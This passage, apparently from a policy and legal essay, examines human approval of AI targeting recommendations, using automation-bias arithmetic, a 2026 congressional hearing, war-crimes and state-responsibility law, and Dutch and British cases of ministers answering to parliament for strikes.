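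The effect of heavy workload is harder to study. The aircraft and drone tests lasted only ten or twelve rounds, so they do not show how participants would have done on the three-hundredth. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an American corps in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. This could give the remaining staff more time for legal and strategic questions, a benefit that Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* concedes would exist "in a perfect world". The reduction in staff also leaves far fewer people who might happen to know, for example, that a building has changed hands.

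Better software may make officers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an improvement cuts the wrong recommendations from 100 to 20 in every 1,000, but officers relax and catch only 10 percent of them instead of 40 percent. Then 18 errors get through instead of 60. But if commanders use the faster system to process 4,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, 72 errors get through, more than before the improvement.

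An officer may also see a problem but approve the strike anyway for fear of overruling the system. No experiment described here reproduced that fear. The cadets, for example, received a little course credit for taking part and would not have to explain later why they had let an enemy commander escape. Lushenko notes that leaders set the culture in which their subordinates adopt AI. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries caused two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the identification system and partly to an organisational habit of leaving it on its automatic settings.

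This cause matters most for accountability. If standing procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting errors to senior military decisions rather than to the operator's bias. It would be unfair to blame only the officer who approved the strike. A minister who had approved those procedures, or demanded a pace that made checking impossible, would also need to explain that decision.

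### What a second approver adds

Governments often respond to doubts about an approver by adding another. Whether this helps depends on which errors the second approver can find that the first could not.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that an officer's check catches 40 percent of the wrong ones. This leaves 60. If a minister then makes an independent check that also catches 40 percent, 36 errors remain. But if the minister reads the same file and finds nothing new, there are still 60. As a formula:

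Errors left = W × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose the software makes 100 wrong recommendations and the officer catches 40 percent of them, leaving 60. If the minister checks independently and catches 40 percent of the remaining errors, 36 get past both checks. If the minister's check finds nothing new, all 60 do.

The 40 percent is an assumption. None of the experiments tested a second reviewer, and Kahn and colleagues leave the study of teams to future research. The formula is still useful because it shows that the number of remaining errors depends on b, not on the minister's rank.

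In practice b would probably lie between zero and 40 percent, even with a careful minister, because some errors leave no trace in the file. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors do leave a trace, such as an old date on a library entry. An officer who notices 80 percent of those catches 40. A minister who is just as good catches eight of the remaining 10, so 52 errors remain. However many more people read the same file, the number cannot fall below 50.

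Adding a minister could increase the number of errors approved. If the officer relaxes because a minister will look at the file later, and catches only 20 errors instead of 40, then 80 errors reach the minister. A minister who catches none of them approves all 80, 20 more than the officer would have let through alone. The extra check also rejects more valid recommendations by mistake. If each approver wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 valid ones, a single check loses 45 and two independent checks lose about 88.

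A minister may feel reassured that the software and an officer agree, and count them as two opinions when the officer has merely accepted the software's. In the drone game, participants who repeated their choice after the robot agreed with them became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though it agreed at random. Lushenko mentions research in which people trusted an AI because they had seen others rely on it.

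Since a minister has time for only about a dozen files a day, even a fully independent check would reach few of the 60 errors. A minister helps more by bringing in information that is missing from the file. Foreign ministry staff might know that an aid agency had rented the warehouse, or a separate team of analysts could examine the original images before learning the software's conclusion. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest a period of deliberation before people receive the AI's advice. They cite an experiment in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals. A minister can also refuse or delay a strike without worrying about what a commander will write in a performance report.

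Even if a minister's approval catches no errors, there is still a good reason to require it for some strikes. It makes it easier for parliament to question someone afterwards, because a named politician saw the file and chose to go ahead, but it does nothing for the people in the 60 wrongly targeted buildings.

### The hearing of September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, heard testimony on human approval of AI recommendations on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation, Military Times reported. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told members. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems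 could recognise a wrong recommendation quickly enough to prevent harm, and gave Ukraine as an example of AI cutting decision times from hours to minutes.

Other witnesses explained why the problem is hard to see from outside. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a compressed process makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, however, warned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can also help verify intelligence.

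The hearing opened with a story from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. No target file would have recorded that panic, so a person who saw the scene only as a marker on a map could have had no reason to stop the attack, even with full legal power to do so.

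Mysyshyn's statement about the button is testimony, not an experimental result, but its logic is sound. A record of approvals shows who pressed the button and when, but if an officer approved 990 of 1,000 recommendations, it cannot show whether the software was excellent or the officer was not really checking. To tell the difference, somebody has to find out afterwards how many of the 990 were wrong.

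Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in May that funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended. Armed forces could also test the approver's check before a war by planting files with known errors among genuine files during an exercise and counting how many of the planted files officers catch. Mysyshyn told the commission that such testing should include realistic time pressure.

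## Criminal and state responsibility for a wrong strike

Suppose the strike on the warehouse kills 30 people who were sheltering inside. The officer who approved the strike honestly believed the file, which did not mention them. The minister had approved the software a year earlier and heard about this strike only afterwards. An international court would probably not convict the officer, the minister, the pilot or the people who built the software, but the state whose forces dropped the bomb may still have broken the law.

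### The officer's honest mistake

The International Criminal Court tries individuals under a treaty, the Rome Statute, which makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In a war between states, it is also a crime to intentionally attack civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the military advantage anticipated. The Statute does not include the crime of excessive harm for conflicts with armed groups. A disproportionate strike on an armed group is still illegal, but the Court cannot try anyone for it as that crime.

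Article 30 of the Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The officer meant to destroy the building, but believed it was a weapons store with hardly anyone inside. The officer therefore did not intend to attack civilians, and did not know that the attack would cause excessive harm.

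Article 32 allows a mistake of fact as a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake does not have to be reasonable. An officer who sincerely believed a careless file has the same defence as one misled by an excellent file, although judges are less likely to believe that anyone was fooled by a very bad file. But an officer who knew the building was only a shelter and was mistaken about the law, thinking it allowed an attack, would normally have no defence.

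A German case resembles the warehouse example, though it involved no AI. In 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. An informant had said that only insurgents were there, but the strike killed dozens of civilians. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because Klein had believed no civilians were present.

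The officer may have broken the rule on precautions by not checking the warehouse properly, but the Rome Statute does not list that failure as a crime. The Court therefore cannot punish an officer for that failure alone, even though it is the most likely fault behind a strike that software recommended.

### The dispute over recklessness

Recklessness falls between intending harm and failing to notice a danger, and roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Many continental legal systems have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees possible harm and accepts it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the Court has read Article 30 as excluding both, and reaffirmed that reading in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

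Other parts of international law may be broader. Additional Protocol I prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians and causing death or serious injury. When the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, it held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find that several international courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient, though not consistently, and conclude that some strikes governments dismiss as mistakes could be war crimes. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that tribunal judgments make recklessness sufficient for war crimes under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

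In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, also in Kunduz, and killed 42 staff and patients. The US military disciplined 16 people but found no war crime. *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016) describes the killing of civilians as reckless or negligent, but not purposeful. On that view, the killings were not a war crime if the law requires intent. If recklessness is enough, a prosecutor has to ask whether anyone knowingly took an unjustified risk.

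Soldiers have reason to fear too broad a standard because they must act on incomplete information. During the debate over Kunduz, Just Security warned that soldiers might see such a standard as illegitimate, which would defeat its purpose of regulating their conduct.

The officer in the warehouse example probably would not be convicted under a recklessness standard either, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC statute* summarises a 2021 article by the lawyer Marta Bo, who found that even *dolus eventualis* would often be missing when humans and machines work together on targeting, partly because the machine changes what people perceive. If the file reads "weapons store, high confidence", the officer does not see the doubts that would have made approval reckless.

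National law can go further. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and many countries treat some careless killings as manslaughter. But the authorities who decide whether to prosecute usually belong to the state that ordered the strike.

### The pilot and the developer

The pilot had less information than the officer, perhaps only coordinates and a description of the target, so the pilot's defence is stronger. But having less information does not always protect the person closest to an accident from being held responsible. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites aviation research which found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Nobody knows whether courts will treat military operators the same way. When Bo wrote, no court had tried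 a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting.

Under some British and American plans, an officer would only monitor strikes, so the officer's fault would be failing to stop an attack. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that people can apparently commit a crime by omission only if the crime is defined by its result. The crimes in Additional Protocol I meet this condition because they require death or serious injury. The Rome Statute's attack crimes punish conduct, such as directing or launching an attack, so an officer who fails to stop one may not have committed these crimes.

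The engineers who trained the program are even further from the strike. They may have chosen the data months earlier and never heard of the town. Under the Rome Statute, somebody who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if their purpose was to make it easier to commit. An engineer who wanted the program to be accurate is unlikely to have had that purpose. A prosecutor would also have to show that the engineers' choices caused the deaths. Bo thinks this test may depend on what they could foresee, and that it may be impossible to apply to a system whose workings nobody can explain.

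Relatives could sue the company instead, but American law gives military suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. Suppliers therefore have good reason to put their warnings in writing.

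### Commanders and ministers

Political theory traditionally holds nations responsible for the decision to go to war and soldiers responsible for their conduct in it. The usual source for this division is *Just and Unjust Wars*, by the philosopher Michael Walzer, and *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which concerns civilian harm in human-AI teams, adopts it. A minister who approves strikes or targeting software does not fit neatly into either category.

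One way criminal law can hold ministers liable is through superior responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a stricter rule for military commanders than for civilian superiors. Public.Law's *Rome Statute* reproduces the civilian test.

| | Military commander, or someone effectively acting as one | Civilian superior |
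|---|---|---|
| What they knew | Knew of the crimes, or "should have known" | Knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
| Whose crimes | Forces under their effective command or control | Subordinates whose activities were within their effective responsibility and control |
| What they failed to do | Take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report the crimes | The same |

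If a unit has deliberately bombed ambulances and 12 reports about it are unread at headquarters, the commander may be guilty, because a competent commander would have read them. A defence minister who never saw the reports would probably not be guilty, but one who read a clear summary and ignored it could meet the civilian test. The difference makes some sense, since a commander controls troops directly and a minister runs a large department. However, it also gives ministers a reason to stay uninformed.

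Judges might not apply the civilian test to every defence minister. The Statute also applies the "should have known" test to people who effectively act as military commanders. Judges could decide that this includes ministers with an operational role, such as the US secretary of defence, who is in the operational chain of command, or Michael Fallon, who authorised the British strike on Reyaad Khan. In November 2024, however, the Court's judges used the civilian category when they issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, Israel's former defence minister, over alleged intentional attacks on civilians, among other charges. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime.

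Both tests fail in the warehouse example because they make a superior liable for subordinates' crimes, and the officer, who made an honest mistake, committed none. The minister is therefore not liable under either test, however careless the supervision was. A paper on the legal site Rethinking SLIC argues similarly that command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and that an autonomous weapon cannot commit one because a machine cannot form the necessary guilty mind. With decision support, a human could form it, but the software may have kept that person from having the knowledge that would make them guilty.

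Criminal liability is still possible in some cases. If an analyst saw children entering the warehouse and deliberately left them out of the file, the analyst may have committed a crime that a superior should have prevented or punished. If the minister knew about the families and ordered the strike anyway, the minister could be directly guilty. The Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent.

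West is more optimistic about holding commanders liable. In her view, the law already forbids them to rely on an AI system unless they are confident that its use complies with humanitarian law, and a commander who relies on one without that confidence is liable whether or not civilians die. This describes commanders' duties well, but a commander can break the rule on precautions, and deserve dismissal for it, without committing a war crime that the Court can try under the Rome Statute.

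### Immunities and states outside the Court

Even with proof of a crime, the Court may have no power over the accused. It normally has jurisdiction if the crime took place on the territory of a member state or the accused is a national of one. A state outside the Court can accept its jurisdiction for a particular crime, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation, though any permanent member can veto the referral. Britain and Australia are members. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran are not, so neither of the normal routes covers the Minab school strike. In theory, the Court could still try an American pilot who bombed a member state.

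The Court must also leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, and reject cases that are not serious enough. A government can therefore keep a case from the Court by genuinely investigating it, even if it decides not to prosecute, unless the investigation is meant to shield the suspect.

Ministers have no immunity before the International Criminal Court, but the Court has no police and depends on states to make arrests. A serving minister may be immune in another country's courts. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held in 2002 that serving foreign ministers are immune from criminal proceedings abroad, even for alleged war crimes. Its judgment did not settle whether defence ministers are. In 2004 a London magistrates' court decided that Israel's defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, was immune and refused to issue a warrant for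 his arrest. Former ministers keep some immunity for official acts, but states disagree about whether this covers war crimes. These rules do not protect a minister from prosecution at home.

### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for a strike even if none of its officials is guilty of a crime. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. As West summarises them, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is simple for a military strike, because armed forces are part of the state, and the state is responsible for what they do even if they exceed their authority.

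It is harder to decide whether there was a breach, which depends on whether the armed forces did everything feasible to verify the target. The deaths of 30 civilians do not prove a breach, since the law tolerates some mistakes. The armed forces may have fallen short of this standard if they could have used a spare drone to look inside the warehouse, or if an aid agency had sent the shelter's coordinates to the defence ministry and nobody passed them on. A criminal court must find that a particular person knew enough to be guilty, whereas a claim against a state can combine what different parts of it knew and did. This makes state responsibility a much better answer to the problem of many hands.

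The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission applied this approach to an attack that killed dozens of civilians near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele in 1998. The commission did not accept that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood. It recognised that the pilots and the people who programmed the aircraft's computers were inexperienced, and that the targeting data might have been wrong. It still held Eritrea liable in 2004 for failing to take all feasible precautions, without having to identify a guilty pilot or programmer.

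West uses the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes's distinction between malfunctions (unforeseeable hardware failures) and errors (unforeseeable software failures). In either case, an individual is criminally liable only if a human was at fault. But West thinks states must answer for errors in autonomous weapons, because anyone who deploys such a weapon accepts that it may behave unpredictably. This argument is weaker for decision support, where officers can reject a bad recommendation, but the duty to verify targets is correspondingly stronger.

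A state responsible for a wrongful strike is legally required to stop the wrongful conduct, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation, but most victims cannot enforce these duties themselves. International claims usually have to come from the victims' government, which may be weak, at war or allied with the state that carried out the strike. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form. The International Criminal Court can order reparations, but only against someone it has convicted.

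Payments to victims' families tend to depend on politics. In 1996, after Iran brought a case at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability. Germany voluntarily paid $5,000 per family after the tanker strike near Kunduz, but in 2016 its highest civil court rejected relatives' claims for damages. The best outcome for the families from the warehouse would probably be a voluntary payment, and its size would depend on the goodwill of the government that carried out the strike.

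Even a government that wants to explain a wrong strike may struggle to do so. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision-support systems can make it hard to trace how a decision to use force came about, especially when their outputs enter the targeting process early. The state might then accept responsibility for the deaths without being able to promise that it had fixed the cause.

### The responsibility-gap argument

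The law's failure to find a guilty person resembles a problem that philosophers raised earlier. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it would be unfair to hold makers and users responsible when a learning machine behaves in ways they can neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He reasoned that the programmer could not determine what a learning machine would do, the commander did not control which target it selected, and the machine could not meaningfully suffer punishment. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

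*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* states the general argument as follows. Some systems are so autonomous that neither their designers nor their users have enough control over them, or enough knowledge of their behaviour, to be responsible for what they do. The systems cannot be responsible either, so nobody is, even if the harm is severe and unjustified.

Human approval of a strike narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it. The argument for the gap was made about autonomous weapons, whereas in the warehouse case a human could have refused the strike. That answers the part of the argument about control, provided the officer had a real opportunity to refuse, but not the part about knowledge. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the legal version of the gap as covering "a human relying on an algorithm" as well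 as an algorithm acting by itself, because in both cases there may be no human with the guilty mind that the crime requires.

Another reply is that choosing to rely on the system is itself blameworthy. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, accepts that someone who cannot explain a decision because it came from an opaque system may still deserve blame for negligence. This reply works if the officer had the time and information to check. Otherwise, much of the blame moves to whoever set those conditions, perhaps a minister who approved the software knowing officers would use it without being able to check it.

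But the blame is for taking a risk, not for murdering 30 people. It can justify dismissal, or a conviction for negligence where national law allows one, but it does not establish the intent that the Rome Statute requires. Zeiser also mentions "blank check" responsibility, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's idea that a person can agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does. This resembles the position of a minister, who must explain a department's mistakes regardless of personal fault. Parliament can hold a minister to such a promise, but a criminal court cannot convict someone of intending an attack just because they promised to take the blame.

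Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, is more sceptical. He argues that autonomous weapons create a troubling responsibility gap only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers, who also make innocent mistakes, such as destroying a civilian vehicle they believe is an enemy tank. Bo answers that there are few statistics on human targeting errors for comparison, and that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate. She also does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. Heller seems right that wrong strikes for which nobody is criminally liable are nothing new. His comparison is less reassuring if faster software leads to many more strikes, because the total number of deaths for which nobody is liable could then rise.

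### Zeiser's attributability gap

Zeiser thinks the usual debate about decision support overlooks the question of whose decision it was, which he calls attributability and separates from the question of who is to blame. A decision is attributable to a person if it reflects that person's own value judgements. There is a gap if a tool contains values that significantly influence the outcome and the user has not endorsed them.

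His main example is a recruiter, Susan, who uses a program to rank job applicants. She makes the final choice but does not know how the program weighs experience against other qualities. Even if the program makes no errors, her decision partly reflects judgements she never made. She would need to know the program's values and accept them, even if they happened to match her own.

Zeiser considers letting users adjust the tool's values, or limiting the tool to describing facts. The second option only partly works, because descriptions contain value judgements too. Suppose a targeting program scores 1,100 buildings, of which 100 are weapons stores. With a low cut-off it finds 95 of the stores but also flags 40 ordinary buildings, while with a high cut-off it finds 80 and wrongly flags 10. Whoever chose the low cut-off decided that finding 15 more stores was worth wrongly flagging 30 more buildings.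 An officer who sees only the label "weapons store" and acts on it is relying on someone else's value judgement.

This argument is about people who approve what software recommends, so it still applies when a human approves the strike. But Zeiser does not discuss targeting in detail, and he leaves open how much the gap matters in particular cases. Officers often act on values that are not their own, because rules of engagement express their government's priorities. That is acceptable in a democracy if somebody with authority chose those priorities and can defend them. For targeting software, it may therefore matter less whether each officer endorses the cut-off than whether a minister or senior commander does. If a supplier's engineer chose the cut-off and nobody in government asked about it, the decision does not really belong to anyone who is accountable for it.

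### What repeated warnings change

Now suppose that for three months before the strike, analysts had been reporting that the program confused shelters with weapons stores, and that both the approving officer and the minister had received the reports.

The content of the warnings matters more than their number. An officer learns very little about this warehouse from a notice that 1 percent of all recommendations are wrong. But if a report shows that four of the last ten warehouses flagged in this town turned out to be shelters, and the officer has no reason to think this one is an exception, there is roughly a 40 percent chance of bombing civilians. Most people would call it reckless to approve the strike without another check. Where recklessness is enough for criminal liability, the warning could turn an excusable mistake into a crime.

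Under Article 30 the officer might still avoid conviction, because knowing there is a 40 percent chance of something happening is not the same as being aware that it will happen. But each specific warning makes a defence of honest mistake harder to believe. Judges can infer from the evidence that an officer knew the truth, especially if the officer avoided watching video that would have confirmed it.

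If a minister's forces carry out 1,000 strikes and 1 percent of them hit the wrong building, the minister can expect about 10 such strikes. If errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the minister knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The natural defence is that nobody directed an attack against those civilians, and that every large air campaign involves some errors. That defence seems convincing at an error rate of 1 percent, but much less so at 50 percent, when the strikes begin to look indiscriminate. Bo notes wide disagreement about what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate in itself.

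Superior responsibility is hard to establish from warnings of this kind. The test for civilian superiors requires information that clearly indicates that subordinates are committing crimes or are about to. A report that software misidentifies buildings indicates that subordinates are making mistakes. It would help a prosecutor only if it also showed that officers knew about the errors and carried on, and if the law treats that as a crime. The minister's legal position is therefore worst when the warning describes officers' conduct as well as the program's performance.

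Hathaway and Khan examined the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that many mistakes came from recurring failures in the system. In the section on reform, which she wrote alone, Hathaway argues that wider criminal liability for individuals would not reduce such mistakes, and that emphasising states' duty to correct the systems that produce them would be more effective. Hathaway and Khan do not analyse AI in detail, but they ask whether people who set up a faulty AI system have a duty to detect and fix its errors.

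Each warning makes it harder for the state to argue that another check was unnecessary. The forces now know that the program confuses shelters with stores, so they can reasonably be expected to look inside the next warehouse if a drone is available. A minister who never reads the reports may gain some protection from criminal law, but this does not protect the state, because the analysts who wrote them are also part of the state.

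## How ministers answer to parliament for strikes

Criminal courts will rarely convict a minister over a mistaken strike, so parliament is usually the only body that can make a minister explain one. This requires the minister to find out what happened and report it accurately. Members must be able to question the minister and check the answers, and the minister must face some consequence if the answers are inadequate. Each of these requirements has gone unmet in strikes that predate AI targeting, so AI did not cause those failures.

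### What the Dutch minister knew and told parliament

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. Munitions stored inside exploded, destroying hundreds of buildings and killing about 70 civilians, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). Some of the dead had fled to Hawija from other parts of Iraq. *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports at least 85 civilian deaths. PAX had interviewed survivors with researchers from Utrecht University and an Iraqi group.

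The Netherlands, part of an American-led coalition, agreed to the strike after US investigators advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. A Dutch officer at coalition headquarters, the "red card holder", could refuse a target, but the Dutch had little information of their own to base a refusal on. A commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the strike in January 2025. One member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, summarised the commission as finding that the Netherlands had failed to build up an independent intelligence position and had knowingly taken a risk by understaffing its post at headquarters.

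The defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, at first declined to confirm whether any civilians had died. The commission found that she later gave parliament "incomplete and incorrect" information about the F-16s' missions, how the Dutch decided to use weapons, and the number of civilian casualties. For example, she told members that the pilot could have called off the attack over concerns about the risks, but the commission found that the pilot had no say.

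It is less clear how much she knew. NL Times reported that the commander of the Dutch detachment left the likelihood of civilian deaths out of his report, which suggests that bad news was lost as it passed up the chain of command. But in May 2025 a Socialist member told the Dutch parliament that the minister and her most senior civil servant had watched video of the strike and its effects the day after. If so, the minister had good reason to suspect civilian deaths, and the main failure was in what she told parliament.

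According to the Dutch government, parliament got a detailed account only in November 2019, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC had revealed the deaths. The ministry told the official inquiry, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija, that the video no longer existed, but it turned up after the commission had reported. In a later letter, the commission complained that the ministry had not cooperated enough and had misinformed it about the existence of a second damage assessment. The commission could not tell whether this was deliberate.

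By the time the story broke, Hennis was the United Nations' special representative in Iraq. She had resigned as minister two years earlier, in 2017, over a mortar accident in Mali that killed two Dutch soldiers. Her successor, Ank Bijleveld, apologised to parliament for the false information and survived a vote of no confidence. In March 2025 the Dutch government apologised again and admitted mistakes at every stage, from the decision to join the mission to how it accounted to parliament. Parliament had also voted for compensation, which led to a €4 million scheme for the region. PAX noted that the commission called this "too little, too late".

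In the parliamentary motion *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording*, Nordkamp and Van Baarle (2025) complained that the Hawija affair had lasted ten years and that the minister had already announced four further inquiries. Each new inquiry can uncover facts, but it also gives a minister a reason to put off the question of who should bear the political consequences.

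The most useful result may be a new reporting rule. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, promised that staff would report even suspected civilian deaths to the ministry's leadership and that parliament would be informed within a week, NL Times reported. Older cases are still coming out. Ten years and three days after Dutch aircraft bombed a building in Mosul, the Ministry of Defence told parliament in *Afronding intern onderzoek geweldsaanwending Mosul, Irak, 22 maart 2016* (2026) that, based on what it now knows, the building was not a legitimate military target.

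Decision-support software from a partner could put a minister in the same position as a partner's intelligence did at Hawija. In August 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The data are probably better than any Britain could collect in peacetime, but a minister who has to explain a mistake by the resulting model may depend on Ukraine to find out what the data contained.

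### How a British minister would find out

The UK Ministry of Defence's study of civilian harm suggests that a defence secretary might struggle to learn of a mistake even when British forces made it. In 2024 the ministry commissioned an independent consultant, who interviewed staff from operational planners to senior commanders and finished in November 2025. The ministry then published a seven-page summary, *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026). The full study will stay unpublished, according to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026).

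The study found that preventing civilian harm was "deeply embedded" in the culture of British targeting. Before a strike, staff watch a target for long periods, involve legal and policy advisers, and make deliberately cautious estimates of collateral damage. But Britain has no single policy for both preventing and responding to civilian harm, and the responsibilities are spread across several sets of rules.

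Britain's response to allegations of civilian deaths is much weaker. It keeps no central register of incidents or allegations. When somebody alleges that a British strike killed civilians, technical experts compare the claim with strike records and usually dismiss it, either for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating there. Nobody systematically records the allegation or the reason for dismissing it. The targeting policy states that an inquiry might follow a strike, but does not specify who would investigate or to what standard.

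Many of the people the consultant interviewed took the absence of credible allegations as evidence that the precautions worked. They may be right, but a force that doesn't track allegations would see few of them even if the precautions were failing. According to the study, this confidence has weakened the incentive to invest in checking whether the precautions work. The study also cautions that the careful methods of recent small campaigns may not hold up in a large war, when staff would have less time and fewer precision weapons.

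Suppose software helps British forces choose 1,000 targets, 10 turn out to be ordinary buildings, and relatives or journalists report six of these. Experts dismiss four of the reports because nobody can supply coordinates, and accept the other two. The defence secretary could then honestly tell Parliament about two mistakes. Without a register, quite possibly nobody would notice that the same program had flagged all six buildings for the same reason.

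The ministry has accepted that it should look again at investigations and responses, and in April 2026 it was preparing advice for ministers. According to the summary, the Netherlands and the United States improved their systems quickly only after strikes that killed many civilians.

### What a minister volunteers

British ministers tell Parliament promptly about some strikes. On 29 April 2025 the Royal Air Force and American forces attacked buildings in Yemen where the Houthis, an armed movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea, were making drones. The defence secretary, Healey, gave a fairly full account the next day in *Defence Secretary Statement to the House of Commons*. He named the aircraft (Typhoons, with Voyager tankers), the bomb (Paveway 4) and the location (15 miles south of Sanaa), and explained the legal basis and purpose of the attack. The government had briefed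 opposition spokespeople and the chair of the Defence Committee that morning.

His only explanation of how the buildings became targets was that "our intelligence analysis identified a cluster of buildings" that the Houthis used. There is no public evidence that AI played any part, but the sentence would be equally true whether an analyst had spent a month on the site or a program had ranked it first on a list that morning. A minister can therefore use the customary wording without misleading anyone, and Parliament will not learn whether software was involved.

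Healey also reported that the initial assessment had found "no evidence of civilian casualties". A minister can hardly say more in an early statement. The significance of that finding depends on who looks for evidence afterwards, and the British study found no set procedure for doing so.

An equivalent statement about a strike that used AI would describe how the target was detected and approved. For the warehouse, the minister might tell the House that a program had flagged the building because of the traffic around it, and that an analyst had agreed after seeing the program's conclusion. The minister would add that nobody had looked inside, that the library entry was two years old, and that the approving officer had spent ten minutes on the file. The minister should also say who had approved the program for this use and how often in tests it had mistaken ordinary buildings for weapons stores.

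Some of this could help an enemy. If the Houthis knew which traffic patterns the program looked for, they could change their own or create false ones near a school. A minister might reasonably give the program's error rate and methods to a committee in private. After the strike, an enemy would probably gain less from knowing that an officer had ten minutes, or whether an analyst had checked the building independently. These details would also embarrass a minister most, so few ministers will disclose them unless members know to ask.

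### Questions about the Khan strike

The RAF drone strike on Reyaad Khan shows how far parliament can question ministers about a strike. The attack, near Raqqa in Syria on 21 August 2015, killed Khan and two men travelling with him, including another British citizen, Ruhul Amin. The prime minister, David Cameron, told the Commons on 7 September, its first sitting day after the summer. He called the strike "a new departure" for Britain and said that the other two men were also Islamic State fighters and that no civilians had died. He answered questions for about two hours.

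The Upper Tribunal's *Corderoy & Anor v The Information Commissioner & Ors* (2017) reproduces his quite detailed account of the decision. The most senior members of the National Security Council, a committee of ministers, agreed that the military should act if the right opportunity arose. The attorney general confirmed that there was a legal basis, and the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, authorised the operation.

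On 16 December Fallon gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*The UK Government’s policy on the use of drones for targeted killing*, 2015). The committee had also asked for the foreign secretary, the attorney general and the military's legal advisers, but the government sent only Fallon. He declined to say when he had authorised the strike, which ministers had attended the meeting, or whether he had made similar decisions before.

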